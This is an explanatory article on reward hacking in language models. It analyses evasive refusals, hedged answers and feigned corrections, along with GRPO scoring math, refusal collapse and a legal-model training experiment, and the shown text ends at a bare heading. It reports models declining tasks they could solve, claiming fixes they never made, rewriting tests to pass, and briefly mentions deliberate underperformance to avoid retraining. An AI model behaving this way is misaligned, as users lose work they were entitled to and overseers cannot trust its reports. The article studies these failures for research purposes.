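# Refusal and feigned correction as reward hacking in language models

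## What counts as evasive refusal, feigned correction and honest abstention

Reward hacking is behaviour that raises a system's training reward without achieving what the designers meant that reward to measure. AI safety researchers have treated it as a practical problem since about 2016, according to *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026). In a typical case from the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a drone rewarded for coverage hovers near its users while its battery drains to a dangerous level.

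Language models can also hack rewards in less obvious ways, such as declining a task they could have done, qualifying an answer until nobody can mark it wrong, or claiming to have fixed an error that is still there. Some reward functions score these behaviours higher than an honest attempt. They are hard to train away because they resemble behaviour worth keeping. A model that accurately reports that it cannot solve a problem helps its user, and a flat penalty on refusals would push it to guess instead.

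### How training turns rewards into behaviour

A language model writes by sampling one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time from a probability distribution, so the same question can produce many different answers. Reinforcement learning uses this variety. A training program samples several answers to a question, gives each a score called the reward, and adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. It then repeats the process with the next question.

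The score usually comes from a program or another model. A reward is called verifiable if a program computes it. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) used an answer checker, which compares the model's response with a reference solution. For code, the program can run unit tests, which are small automatic checks on what the code does. The reward in *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) gives code half a point for compiling and three more for passing every test.

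When a program can't score the answers, trainers use a learned reward model, typically trained on comparisons between answers to the same question so that its scores approximate human preferences. They can also use a judge, a language model that scores another model's output, for instance by checking a customer-service transcript to decide whether the agent finished the job. Both programs and models can give wrong scores. A test suite covers only the cases its author thought of, and a learned reward model may reward style or length because these happen to correlate with what people like, as *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) points out.

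Much of the recent work trains with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. GRPO compares each answer only with the other answers to the same question. It takes the answer's reward, subtracts the mean reward of the group and divides by the group's standard deviation:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes an answer more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) gives a correct answer a score of 1, a wrong answer −1, and "I don't know" a value that the experimenter chooses, called the abstention reward. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) treats this reward as a way to control how often the model declines. The following two invented groups of eight answers show the effect on refusals when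 the abstention reward is 0.

| Answer | Reward | Advantage on a hard question (1 right, 5 wrong, 2 declined) | Advantage on an easier question (6 right, 2 declined) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 | +2.12 | +0.58 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | +0.71 | −1.73 |
| Wrong | −1 | −0.71 | – |

Declining scores above the group average on the hard question, so it becomes more likely even though it solved nothing. On the easier question it scores well below the average and becomes less likely. A designer would want roughly this result, but it depends on the rewards as well as on the model's ability. With a harsher penalty for wrong answers, declining has a higher expected reward than answering even on questions the model usually gets right.

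If all eight answers decline, they all earn the same reward, so every advantage is zero and the question contributes nothing to the update. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) notes that this holds for any group whose answers all earn the same reward, however many of them are wrong. This matters for refusal collapse, in which training leads the model to decline nearly everything, because a collapsed model produces few attempts for GRPO to reinforce. Some versions of GRPO omit the division by the standard deviation. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) uses such a version and calculates that restoring the division would shift the payoffs at which a model switches from one behaviour to another.

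### Declining a task

Suppose a user asks a model how many ways there are to cover a 3-by-12 board with dominoes, and the model replies that it cannot solve this reliably. A researcher then makes it try twenty times. If it finds the right number, 2,131, on fourteen of those tries, the reply was an evasive refusal, meaning the model declined a legitimate task that it had a fair chance of doing. If it fails all twenty times, the same reply was an honest abstention, which means declining or admitting failure when the model is unlikely to succeed, and saying so accurately.

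The model might also have replied that the count "probably runs to the low thousands, depending on which arrangements one treats as distinct". This is hedging, which means giving an answer so qualified or non-committal that nobody can mark it wrong. A strict answer checker would give it no credit, but a lenient judge might accept it.

Evasive refusal differs from honest abstention in what the model could have done, which the reply does not show. A reward that depends only on the reply therefore has to give both the same score. Written definitions have the same problem. The grading guide in *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), a study of how AI agents persuade and deceive one another, counts an agent as deceptive if it pretends it cannot do something, but exempts an agent "honestly conceding that it has run out of options". This distinction is right, but a grader needs to know what the agent's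 options were to apply it.

One way to tell an evasive refusal from an honest one is to look at the model's other attempts at the same question. *TIAR* (2026) estimates how often the model is right when it tries, using the attempts among the answers GRPO has already sampled. The estimate takes almost no extra computation, but it is rough because each group holds few answers, and it fails on questions the model has stopped trying to answer, where it is most needed. *Abstain-R1* (2026) instead checks whether the question has a solution, and penalises the model for declining if it does. This penalises honest abstentions as well as evasive refusals, because a solvable problem can still be too hard for the model.

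A model's internal activations may help tell these behaviors apart. Bottman and Oblomkov trained a 3-billion-parameter model to say whether a conclusion follows from a set of rules. In some runs, the rewards drove it to answer "derivable" almost regardless of the truth. Before training, they had fitted a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations. In the collapsed models, this probe still ranked true cases above false ones 92 to 99% of the time, so the activations still held the information even though the answers no longer reflected it. The result is at most encouraging, because it comes from one synthetic task and a small model, and the failure was bluffing rather than refusal.

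The threshold for a "fair chance" is still unsettled. Fourteen out of twenty clearly meets it, but three out of twenty is harder to judge, and the threshold has to depend on how much a wrong answer would harm the user.

### Cannot and should not

Models also decline harmful requests because developers trained them not to help. In *Cannot or Should Not?*, von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues (2024) sorted refusals into 16 categories under the two headings in their title. "Should not" includes privacy, legality and explicit content. "Cannot" covers missing information, missing capabilities such as drawing pictures, and a category they call skills, which includes declining a complex calculation "instead of hallucinating an answer". They gave up on keeping the categories separate. For example, a text-only model that declines to draw an explicit image has both kinds of reason.

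Evasive refusal, in the sense used for the domino question, belongs under "cannot". Research has mostly focused on the other heading, approaching non-compliance as a matter of safety, as Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) observe in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*. A refusal's wording is a poor guide to which kind it is. Guidance for OpenAI's models, quoted in *SpecEval* (2025), asks that a refusal consist of a short apology and "a brief statement of inability", and gives "I can't help with that" as an example. A safety refusal in that form reads like an admission that the model is unable to do the task.

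Refusals for lack of knowledge and refusals for safety overlap in the model's internal activations as well as in phrasing. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) built 213 matched sets of prompts. Each set contained one request that a model should decline for lack of knowledge, one that it should decline for safety, and a similar but acceptable version of each. In six models, they measured how the activations shift between a declined prompt and its acceptable version. At the layer where the two shifts were most alike, their cosine similarity was 0.70 to 0.79, where 1 would mean the same direction. The two kinds of refusal differed mainly in the later layers. Son and colleagues conclude that the decision to refuse comes before the specific reason for refusing is determined.

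If that is right, training against one kind of refusal could weaken the other, so anyone who penalises evasive refusals should also monitor safety refusals. The evidence is indirect, because the study's "knowledge" prompts ask about fictional or otherwise unsupported things, which even a highly capable model couldn't answer. Models may respond differently to hard but solvable problems.

### Feigned correction

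In a second invented case, a user tells a coding agent (a model that can edit files and run commands) that a function for calculating ages crashes when the birthday is 29 February. Feigned correction means appearing to have fixed such an error without fixing it, and it comes in three forms.

A cosmetic revision changes the wording or form of an answer but leaves the error in place. For example, an agent's second version of a program might have clearer variable names and a tidier comment but still crash on 29 February. Kumar and colleagues describe a training outcome that leads to such revisions, in which the model learns to give its best answer first and then makes "superficial or no modifications in the second attempt".

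In a false success, the agent reports that it has corrected the leap-year handling, but the file shows that it has not. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studies this in agents that handle customer service and personal apps, where its frequency varies widely with the setting. In one example, an airline agent confirms a changed reservation and a $686 refund, but the database has no record of either.

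An agent may give a degraded first answer even though it could have written a working function, because training has rewarded it for the repair that follows. The final code works, so a check on the outcome doesn't reveal that the improvement is fake. Kumar and colleagues use a bonus for progress between attempts to encourage real corrections, but on its own this bonus would also reward feigned ones. In the first stage of their training, they keep the model's first attempts close to those it produced before training.

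A correction can also be only partly feigned. *Incident-Arena* (2026) lists among its exploits an agent making a temporary recovery instead of a durable fix in order to pass the checks.

In an honest failure, unlike a false success, the model reports that it failed the task. Advani's examples include "I'm unable to apply that override". The benchmark behind his customer-service data gives both outcomes a reward of zero because both leave the database in the wrong state. Training on that score would therefore not favor honest failures over false successes. Advani classifies the customer-service cases by the wording of the closing message, so an agent that says it is unable to do something counts as an honest failure even if it could have done it. Some of these cases may well be evasive refusals.

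### When a behaviour counts as reward hacking

Models also decline, hedge and leave bugs in place for reasons other than reward hacking, such as misjudging what they can do or repeating phrases that were common in their training text. Kumar and colleagues trained models to imitate worked examples of corrections, and the resulting models were overly cautious and often left the first answer unchanged on the second attempt. This stage of training used no reward, so the models picked up the habit from the data. Even researchers who build tests for reward hacking find the label hard to apply. *EvilGenie* (2025) reports "significant ambiguities", such as whether an agent that rewrites a faulty test file has cheated or helped.

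A workable test for reward hacking is to vary the reward and measure how often the behaviour occurs. The behaviour counts as reward hacking if it becomes more common when it is rewarded and less common when it no longer is. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, similarly recommends that researchers report whether a behaviour persists after they close the loophole.

Bottman and Oblomkov's comparison is nearly ideal for identifying evasive refusals, because it changed only the payoff and kept the model and problems the same. They trained a small model on grade-school maths, giving it 1 point for a right answer, nothing for "I don't know" and a penalty for a wrong answer. Before this training, the model was right about 70% of the time when it answered. With a penalty that works out at roughly 3 points, it kept answering. With a penalty of roughly 9 points, it ended up answering at most 3% of the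 problems, so it was saying "I don't know" to problems it could have solved. The lower penalty was tested in only one run and the higher one in two, but error or habit can't easily explain the difference.

Work on code offers similar comparisons. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) uses a training environment with known loopholes and a control version with all of them patched. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, the change happens within one run. The models first try to rewrite the tests and fail, so the attempts earn little reward and die out. From about step 25, they find a rewrite that works, and it becomes the dominant behavior.

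*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) compares two models after training on deliberately hackable tasks and after training on ordinary coding tasks. On a benchmark of coding problems where a model can pass all the tests only by cheating, the models cheated on 52% and 13% of problems after training on the hackable tasks, and on 0.5% and 6.4% after training on the ordinary ones. On a different benchmark, however, ordinary training raised one model's hacking rate from 23% to 30%, so some apparent hacking occurs even when the reward wasn't designed to be hackable.

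Where nobody has run a comparison, a weaker sign is reward that rises while accuracy falls. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a run where this happened, and notes that such a run looks like a success until someone checks accuracy on separate questions.

The test does not depend on the model's intent. GRPO's formula includes rewards but not why the model produced an answer, and *AI Finds A Way* (2026) observes that a reward-hacking system is often optimising its objective exactly as written. Deliberate underperformance to avoid retraining is a separate problem, because the model's aim is not to collect the reward.

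The test can mislead in either direction. A reward may favour a behaviour that never appears, because training can only strengthen what the model already tries now and then. *Countdown-Code* (2026) removed every example of hacking from the material a model had imitated before reinforcement learning, then ran the identical training with the loophole still open, and hacking stayed near zero. A drop in the behaviour can also mislead. When *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) penalised the hacks it could detect, the models switched to others that went undetected. A penalty on the words "I don't know" could likewise remove refusals from the count while hedged answers and confident guesses took their place.

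## Theory: when a scoring rule makes declining the best-paid answer

Whether it pays a model to decline depends on three rewards and one probability. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns *w*, and "I don't know" earns *a*. A model with a chance *p* of being right earns p + (1 − p)w on average by answering, and *a* for certain by declining. Answering therefore pays when

p > (a − w) / (1 − w)

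The right-hand side is the threshold. The table shows its value for four settings and how each applies to the model that could solve the domino puzzle on fourteen of twenty tries, so p = 0.7.

| Wrong answer (w) | Declining (a) | Threshold | Average reward for answering at p = 0.7 | Best-paid reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% | 0.70 | Answer |
| 0 | 0.05 | 5% | 0.70 | Answer |
| −1 | 0 | 50% | 0.40 | Answer |
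| −3 | 0 | 75% | −0.20 | Decline |

If wrong answers carry no penalty and declining earns no reward, a guess never scores worse than a refusal, however hopeless the question. A penalty of 3 for a wrong answer makes refusal the reply with the highest expected score. The designer may want this if a wrong domino count would do three times as much harm as a right one does good. Otherwise, the scoring rule rewards evasive refusals.

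Adding the same amount to all three rewards, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, does not change the threshold. If a correct answer earns 1, a penalty of 3 for a wrong answer with nothing for declining is equivalent to no penalty with 0.75 for declining. A model that maximises its average score will therefore behave the same under either rule, even though the abstention reward may seem gentler.

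C. K. Chow published the rule in 1970 for recognition systems that may reject an input, and it became a foundation of selective prediction, the study of models that may decline. That field judges a model on its coverage (the share of questions it answers) and its accuracy on those it answers. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) shows that if a model knows its chance of being right and follows the rule, its accuracy on the questions it answers will be at least as high as the threshold. Coverage matters too, because a model could also meet an 80% accuracy target by answering only the questions it is 99% sure of and declining the rest.

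### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Most tests of language models use the scoring rule in the first row of the table. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this is a large part of why models keep stating falsehoods with confidence.

Their argument starts with pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't work them out from other facts. They expect a freshly pretrained model to invent at least 20% of birthdays if 20% of the birthdays in its training text appear exactly once, even if the text contains no errors. Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know" instead, which is why OpenAI's summary of the work, *Why language models hallucinate*, says hallucinations are not inevitable.

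Kalai and colleagues prove that if a right answer scores 1 and everything else scores 0, declining is never the best reply, whatever the model believes about the answer. A model that always guesses will therefore outscore an otherwise identical model that admits when it is unsure. Kalai and colleagues also looked at ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". Developers use such scores to choose between models and training methods, so this grading can influence a model even if nobody trains on the benchmark.

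Their remedy is to state the scoring rule in the question. A test might tell the model to answer only if it is more than 75% confident, because a wrong answer loses 3 points and "I don't know" scores 0. For a confidence target of *t*, the penalty is t/(1 − t). (The 2025 text prints a penalty of 2 for the 75% target, but its own formula gives 3.) If the target is stated, one model can in principle do best at every target, whereas with a hidden penalty it has to guess how cautious to be. A tester can also audit the model by asking the same questions at several targets and checking whether it declines more often as the penalty rises.

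Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tried this on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, with 4,326 short factual questions. They compared each model's plain answers with a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice and declines if the two answers disagree. Under ordinary grading the safeguard reduced errors but also reduced accuracy, so a developer chasing accuracy would reject it. With the scoring stated in the question, the safeguard won at every penalty they tried. (At a penalty of zero they changed it to pick the better of the two answers, since declining could not help.)

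In the same test, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard when the error penalty was 3 or 9. Answering "I don't know" to all 4,326 questions would have scored higher.

One reply to the incentive argument, *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025), agrees that abstention helps but locates the problem in the model's picture of the world, since a model can retrieve the right fact and still misread it. This matters for reducing errors but does little to weaken the incentive argument, because the threshold depends on how often a model is right, not on why it goes wrong. Futurism's *Cure Worse Than the Disease* reports a University of Sheffield author's warning that what OpenAI called a "straightforward fix" could be ruinous for business. If refusals drive customers away, a designer can represent that loss by lowering *a*, which lowers the threshold.

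A more damaging reply is that models may ignore the stated rule. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, told 11 frontier models that they would lose 1, 5, 25 or 100 points for a wrong answer and that they could decline. The models typically declined less than 1% of the time while getting more than 10% of questions wrong. In the 2026 test by Kalai and colleagues, models declined more at higher targets, but not enough to avoid negative scores. The results may differ because the first study used questions on school maths, medicine and science while the second used obscure facts, or because the second tested newer models. Either way, stating the penalty in the prompt seems too weak to undo the habit of answering, which is the main argument for building the penalty into training.

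The scheme does not account for hedged answers, though Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that replies are not limited to right, wrong and "I don't know". Suppose a judge accepts a vague answer with probability *h* and otherwise marks it wrong. Hedging then scores better than a plain answer whenever *h* is greater than *p*, and better than declining whenever *h* is above the threshold. A lenient judge can therefore make hedging the highest-scoring reply to every hard question, whatever the penalty.

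### Why training can miss the threshold

The formula describes a model that always gives the reply with the higher expected score, given its chance of being right. Training only adjusts probabilities after each batch of sampled answers, and it can produce different behaviour. For example, Bottman and Oblomkov's maths model kept answering under a penalty of roughly 3, although the table shows a higher expected score for declining at the model's starting accuracy. Its accuracy may have passed 75% during training. Other departures from the formula make refusal more likely.

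The *p* in the formula is the model's current chance of being right, not its chance after practice. Suppose a model solves a type of problem 20% of the time but could learn to solve it 80% of the time. With w = −1 and a = 0, an attempt is worth −0.6 now and would be worth +0.6 after that learning. Training responds only to the current value, so it makes declining more likely, which removes the attempts the model would have learned from.

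A model that usually declines gets much less practice. If it attempts the problem every time, a group of eight samples has an 83% chance of containing at least one right answer for training to reinforce. That chance drops to 1.6% if the model attempts the problem only 1% of the time.

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, show how a scoring rule that favors declining can lead a model to refuse everything. In their analysis, every update to the choice between answering and declining contains the factor s(1 − s), where *s* is the probability of answering. This factor is 0.25 when the model answers half the time but about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time, so once a model has nearly stopped answering, rewards barely change how often it answers.

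Trainers often add a KL penalty, which penalises drift away from the original model. Che and colleagues show that the penalty's pull back towards answering contains the same factor as the reward's pull and fades along with it. Meanwhile, the average reward climbs from below zero towards zero, so a chart of the training run shows steady improvement.

Their proof requires that answering every question loses points on average, which can't happen in the first row of the table. It also requires different questions to share the mechanism that decides whether to answer, because losses on hard questions suppress answers to easy ones through that mechanism. If the model could learn a separate decision for each question, it would end up close to Chow's rule. The proof covers only a simplified decision layer, but Che and colleagues also saw the collapse in ordinary language models, as did Mohamadi and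 colleagues at a penalty of 20.

The first condition is easy to meet by accident. Che and colleagues cite a 2025 leaderboard that subtracts a point for each error, and at least 33 of the more than 36 frontier models on it scored below zero. A developer who trained on similar questions with the same penalty would start with a model that scores better, on average, by declining than by answering.

GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation when it computes advantages, which can erase the size of the reward. In an invented group of eight replies, seven wrong answers score 0 and one refusal scores 0.05. The mean is 0.00625 and the standard deviation about 0.0165, so the refusal's advantage is 0.04375 / 0.0165, or about 2.65. If the group has a right answer scoring 1 instead of the refusal, the reward is twenty times larger, but the mean rises to 0.125 and the standard deviation to about 0.331,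 so the advantage is exactly the square root of 7 in both cases.

He et al. derive a general rule for groups that contain only two different rewards. If a fraction ρ of the replies got the higher reward, each of those replies has an advantage of √((1 − ρ)/ρ), which depends on how many replies got that reward and not on its size. Only groups with three different rewards keep some information about size, and such groups were rare in their training runs and became rarer.

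This can move the threshold a long way. In the second row of the table, declining earns 0.05, so the threshold should be 5%. A model that is right 10% of the time ought to answer, because an attempt earns 0.10 on average, twice as much as a refusal. But in a group of one refusal and seven such attempts, all seven attempts fail 48% of the time, and the refusal then gets an advantage of 2.65. When at least one attempt succeeds, the refusal usually gets only a small negative advantage. Its average advantage is about +1.1, so training makes refusing more likely. For this mix, the break-even point is a success rate of about 24%. Without the division, the refusal's average advantage would be about −0.04, and training would correctly discourage refusing. These numbers are calculated for an invented group, and a real run would mix groups of many kinds.

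The distortion grows as refusals become more common. Che and colleagues consider groups in which at most one reply is an answer and the rest are refusals. The lone answer's advantage is positive if it is right and negative if it is wrong, but its size is the same whatever the penalty for being wrong. The threshold therefore moves to 50%, even if the designer wanted 5% or 75%. If the designer wanted 75%, the model learns to guess more than it should. Che and colleagues point out that a penalty of 1 already implies a 50% threshold, so the distortion is harmless there, and they think this helps explain why methods such as *TIAR* have reported good results.

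Small rewards for partial success cause similar trouble in code. Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025), in *Kevin*, used GRPO to train a model to write fast programs for graphics processors. When they also rewarded code for compiling or running, the model over-optimised for those steps and produced programs that compiled but weren't necessarily correct. A weaker starting model hacked the reward and failed to learn, which they give as a reason to start with a model that already succeeds fairly often. Normalisation may have contributed, because in their groups of 16, a single rewarded program among 15 failures gets an advantage of about 3.9, whether it solved the task or tricked the checker.

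Dropping the division restores the size of the reward, but a 99% target then implies a penalty of 99 points, and a few such errors can outweigh everything else the model is learning. He and colleagues therefore scale down all three rewards at high targets, which leaves the threshold unchanged. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model this way, with the target stated in each prompt. As the target rose from 10% to 90%, the share of questions the model declined rose from about 19% to about 49%. Its accuracy on the rest rose from about 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% target. A model trained with an earlier method that kept the division barely responded to the target. Dropping the division does not prevent collapse, however, since Che and colleagues' experiments on full models already did without it.

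**Effort.** Solving a problem can take thousands of tokens and declining takes a few. If an attempt costs *c* in reward, answering pays only when

p > (a − w + c) / (1 − w)

With w = 0 and a = 0, a penalty of 0.05 creates a threshold of 5% where there was none. Normalisation then magnifies the penalty's effect. If seven failed attempts each lose 0.01 for their length and one refusal loses nothing, the refusal's advantage is again 2.65.

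A reward can penalise attempts without anyone meaning to discourage them. Mohamadi and colleagues penalised replies that ran past 4,096 tokens half as much as wrong answers, and a long attempt is more likely to hit that limit than a quick "I don't know". The KL penalty can also discourage attempts. Che and colleagues show that it applies only to the kind of reply a model actually gives, so a model whose solutions have drifted far from the original can avoid the penalty by declining. In *Knowing When to Quit*, the model can decline partway through a solution, which stops the writing at once and earns a fixed reward. That is a sensible way to save computation on a hopeless problem, but it also makes quitting attractive whenever finishing would take a lot more computation. There is little direct evidence that saving effort causes refusals, so this mechanism is plausible but less certain than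 the other two.

### "Cannot" and "will not" earn the same reward

An evasive refusal and an honest abstention can use the same words, so the reply alone doesn't show whether a model won't answer or can't. A reward based only on the reply therefore has an identification problem that no choice of *a* solves. Raising *a* increases the reward for evasion as well as honesty, and lowering it encourages models to guess when they can't solve a problem.

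The threshold can indirectly reveal whether a model could solve a problem. A model that could solve it gives up more score by declining than one that could not, so a perfect score-maximiser with that ability would answer. This works only if the threshold is below the model's real ability and the model keeps making enough attempts to learn how they score. GRPO's normalisation can break the first condition, and refusal collapse breaks the second.

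Research on false answers faces the same difficulty. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and bad incentives as causes of hallucination but do not separate them empirically. It compares questions about obscure but real things with questions that have no answer. The model is about equally unable to answer both kinds, but the honest reply differs. A similar design for refusals would hold ability fixed and vary the reward.

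To price the two kinds of refusal differently, a trainer needs information from outside the reply.

The most direct way to set the reward for declining is to estimate the model's ability on each question. *CalibraRL* (2026), which trains models to answer questions from retrieved documents, took questions to which the model had sometimes replied "I don't know" and checked its other replies. On many of these questions its attempts were mostly wrong, but on some they were right more than half the time, and on a few nearly always. The method therefore ties the reward for declining to the model's record on each question. *TIAR* calculates such a reward as the loss that declining avoids minus the gain it gives up. With rewards of 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, this is −0.6 for a model that is right 80% of the time and +0.6 for one that is right 20% of the time. Such a reward fails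 on questions the model always declines, and it would also increase if the model's attempts got worse.

Abstentions are easier to check when the agent gives a concrete reason, such as a missing file or an equation with no solution, because a program can often confirm it. But if a trainer rewarded only confirmed reasons, honest abstentions on hard but solvable problems would get no reward, which is the same limit *Abstain-R1* has.

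Forcing an attempt better distinguishes a model that will not answer from one that cannot. After training had driven a 1.5-billion-parameter model to decline questions it used to answer, Che and colleagues made it answer each one 256 times. It was right 94 to 97% of the time. This is about as clear a demonstration of unwillingness as a behavioural test can give, and it works because the forced answers had no effect on the reward. If a refusal were rewarded because a forced attempt failed, the model would have an incentive to fail. A trainer who wants to include forced attempts in the reward would have to reward a right answer more than a refusal confirmed by a failed attempt. The confidence targets proposed by Kalai and colleagues offer a ready-made way to elicit such attempts, since a target of zero calls for the model's best guess.

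The record of work can also help, especially with agents. If a coding agent says it cannot reproduce a crash, its log shows whether it ran the program. But a model that didn't try wasn't necessarily wrong to decline, since it may be right to skip a hopeless attempt. Rewarding visible effort would encourage it to run pointless commands before giving up.

### Scoring confidence instead of refusals

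A trainer can also avoid choosing a score for refusals by having the model answer every question and report a confidence *c* between 0 and 1. Whoever deploys the model then decides how much confidence an answer needs before users see it. This approach requires training with a proper scoring rule, which gives the highest average score when the reported confidence equals the true chance of being right.

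Under the Brier score, a standard scoring rule, an answer given with confidence c scores 1 − (1 − c)² if it is right and 1 − c² if it is wrong. A model that is right 70% of the time averages 0.79 if it reports 0.7, 0.70 if it claims certainty, and 0.30 if it claims to have no chance of being right. Feigned inability therefore lowers the model's expected score, even though the rule has no separate penalty for it.

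The Brier score can also reward a model for getting worse. A model that accurately reports its chance p of being right scores 1 − p(1 − p) on average, which is lowest when p is 50%. At 30% it scores 0.79, but it would score 1 if it made itself always wrong and said so. Che and colleagues prove that training on the Brier score alone creates this incentive on any question the model has less than a 50% chance of getting right. They therefore add a bonus for right answers. If the bonus is larger than 1, improvement raises the score at every level of ability. In their analysis, this combined score also avoids refusal collapse, because the model never stops answering and so keeps receiving useful feedback.

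Experiments do not clearly favour this approach over assigning a reward to refusals. On competition maths problems, Mohamadi and colleagues compared their penalty-trained models with one trained to state its confidence. The two did equally well when errors carried no penalty, and the penalty-trained models did better when errors were penalised. In tests by He and colleagues, their method was about as well calibrated as confidence training at 4 billion parameters and less overconfident at 30 billion. Che and colleagues used a simple classifier to read confidence from the model's internal activations, so they have not shown that the score works on confidence a model states in words. The guarantee also depends on a program checking the answers, and it weakens in proportion to how often a judge gives credit for hedged answers.

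## Training experiments with imperfect rewards: models that stall, hedge or over-refuse

A model can learn to avoid answering even when its designers never rewarded it for declining. This can happen whenever the reward measures a quality that an evasive reply can have as easily as a real answer, such as length or a cautious tone. Sahoo and Shenk (2026) produced an extreme case in *Better Call Reward* by rewarding a model for sounding like a lawyer, whether or not it answered the question.

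### A legal model that stopped answering

Sahoo and Shenk used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on yes-or-no questions from 16 tasks in LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tests. The tasks cover topics such as hearsay, jurisdiction and judicial ethics. Each prompt told the model to finish with "Answer: Yes" or "Answer: No", and replies could not exceed 256 tokens.

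The reward counted the citations, legal terms and words in a reply. It expressed each count as a number of standard deviations above or below the original model's average, limited to 3 in either direction, and combined them:

reward = 1.0 × citations + 0.7 × legal terms + 0.3 × length

A reply therefore earned the same reward whether its answer was right, wrong or missing. The table compares the model's replies to 320 new questions before and after training.

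| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly | 50.0% | 7.2% |
| Replies with an answer in the required format | 90.0% | 10.9% |
| Accuracy when the model answered | 55.6% | 65.7% |
| Citations per reply | 0.06 | 0.61 |
| Legal terms per reply | 0.09 | 1.08 |
| Words per reply | 107 | 193 |

The model got far fewer questions right because it had nearly stopped answering them. In one example, the original model correctly replied "Answer: Yes" to a question about a contract's severability clause. The trained model wrote 203 words on how one invalid provision leaves the rest of the agreement in force, but never gave an answer. The reply contained no citations or legal terms, so only its length earned a high score.

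The original model was close to chance overall, but it could do some of the tasks. On one of the jurisdiction tasks it was right on 17 of 20 questions, and after training it answered only 2 of the 20.

Sahoo and Shenk also logged a correctness score that they didn't use in training. It gave 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for no answer, and it stayed near zero throughout. The figures in the table work out to about 0.10 before training and 0.03 afterwards. A model that does little better than chance on yes-or-no questions scores close to zero whether it answers or not, so a developer watching only this score could have missed the collapse. A second monitor, designed to detect text that merely looks lawyerly, failed because it depended mostly on length. The reward was already making replies longer, so nearly every reply from the trained model scored close to the maximum. The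 share of replies that contained an answer was a much better warning sign.

### Strategic abstention or a token limit?

Sahoo and Shenk call this behaviour "strategic abstention" in their subtitle and support the label with a proposition. They assume that the model can write equally long, citation-heavy text with or without an answer. Under this assumption, a policy that never answers earns at least as much reward as any policy whose replies have the same average length, citations and legal terms. It earns strictly more than a policy that sometimes gives short answers, because a bare "Answer: Yes" has few words and no citations.

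The proposition holds, but it proves less than the label suggests. A long essay that ends with "Answer: Yes" earns just as much as the same essay without the answer, so never answering is only one of several optimal policies. Long replies earn strictly more than short ones, whether or not they include an answer. Since adding an answer to a long reply doesn't change the reward, something else must have caused the model to stop answering.

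The token limit is the most likely cause. The length reward kept rising until a reply reached about 308 words, but the 256-token limit allowed only about 190. Average length grew from 136 tokens at the fifth update to about 250 over the second half of training and ended at exactly 256. The prompt asked for the answer in the last line, which is the first part lost when a reply is cut off.

The reward's settings give an estimate of how much reward the model loses by answering. Each extra word added about 0.0045 to the reward. The answer line counts as two words, so writing it barely changes the reward, but stopping 20 words early to leave room for it loses about 0.09. GRPO magnifies small differences like this when the replies in a group are otherwise alike.

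Sahoo and Shenk acknowledge that they can't yet tell whether the model learned to avoid committing to an answer or the limit cut its answers off. The cutoff is the simpler explanation and fits the lengths well. They suggest running the trained model again with a higher limit. If the answers return, the limit was cutting them off. If the model finishes its essay and stops without answering, it has learned to leave the answer out. A model that has learned to fill any available space might also keep writing until it reaches the new limit. A tester could then add "Answer:" to the unfinished text and let the model complete it, much as Che and colleagues forced their collapsed model to answer.

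The behaviour is reward hacking under either explanation, because the reward rose while the model became nearly useless. But "abstention" suggests that the model declined to answer, and a reply that stops mid-sentence is poor evidence of that.

Accuracy among answered questions rose from 55.6% to 65.7%, but this is weak evidence that the model kept its legal ability and withheld its answers. The 65.7% figure is based on 35 answers, 23 of them right, and Sahoo and Shenk give a 95% confidence interval of 49% to 79%. The mix of answered questions also changed. Two of the 16 tasks supplied 18 of the 35 answers, and with the same mix the original model would have been right about 59% of the time, which leaves an improvement of two or three answers. On a separate set of 84 questions, the trained model answered only five and got one right.

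The right fix depends on why the answers are missing. If the length limit cut them off, a designer can ask the model to give its answer first and stop rewarding length beyond what fits. Neither change would penalise a model for honestly saying that it doesn't know. Sahoo and Shenk also propose a penalty of at least 0.5 for any reply without a yes or no, which would penalise honest abstention as much as stalling.

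Their other proposal is to add the correctness score to the reward. They calculate that it needs a weight of more than about 2 for a bare right answer to compete with a long essay. This assumes the answer is certain to be right. A model that is right 55.6% of the time gains an average of only 0.11 per unit of weight by answering, so the weight would have to be about 19. If the model wrote a long reply and stopped 20 words early to give its answer, a weight of about 0.8 would be enough. The experiment used one model, one set of weights and one random seed, so these numbers are a rough guide at best.

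### Search queries that name several intents

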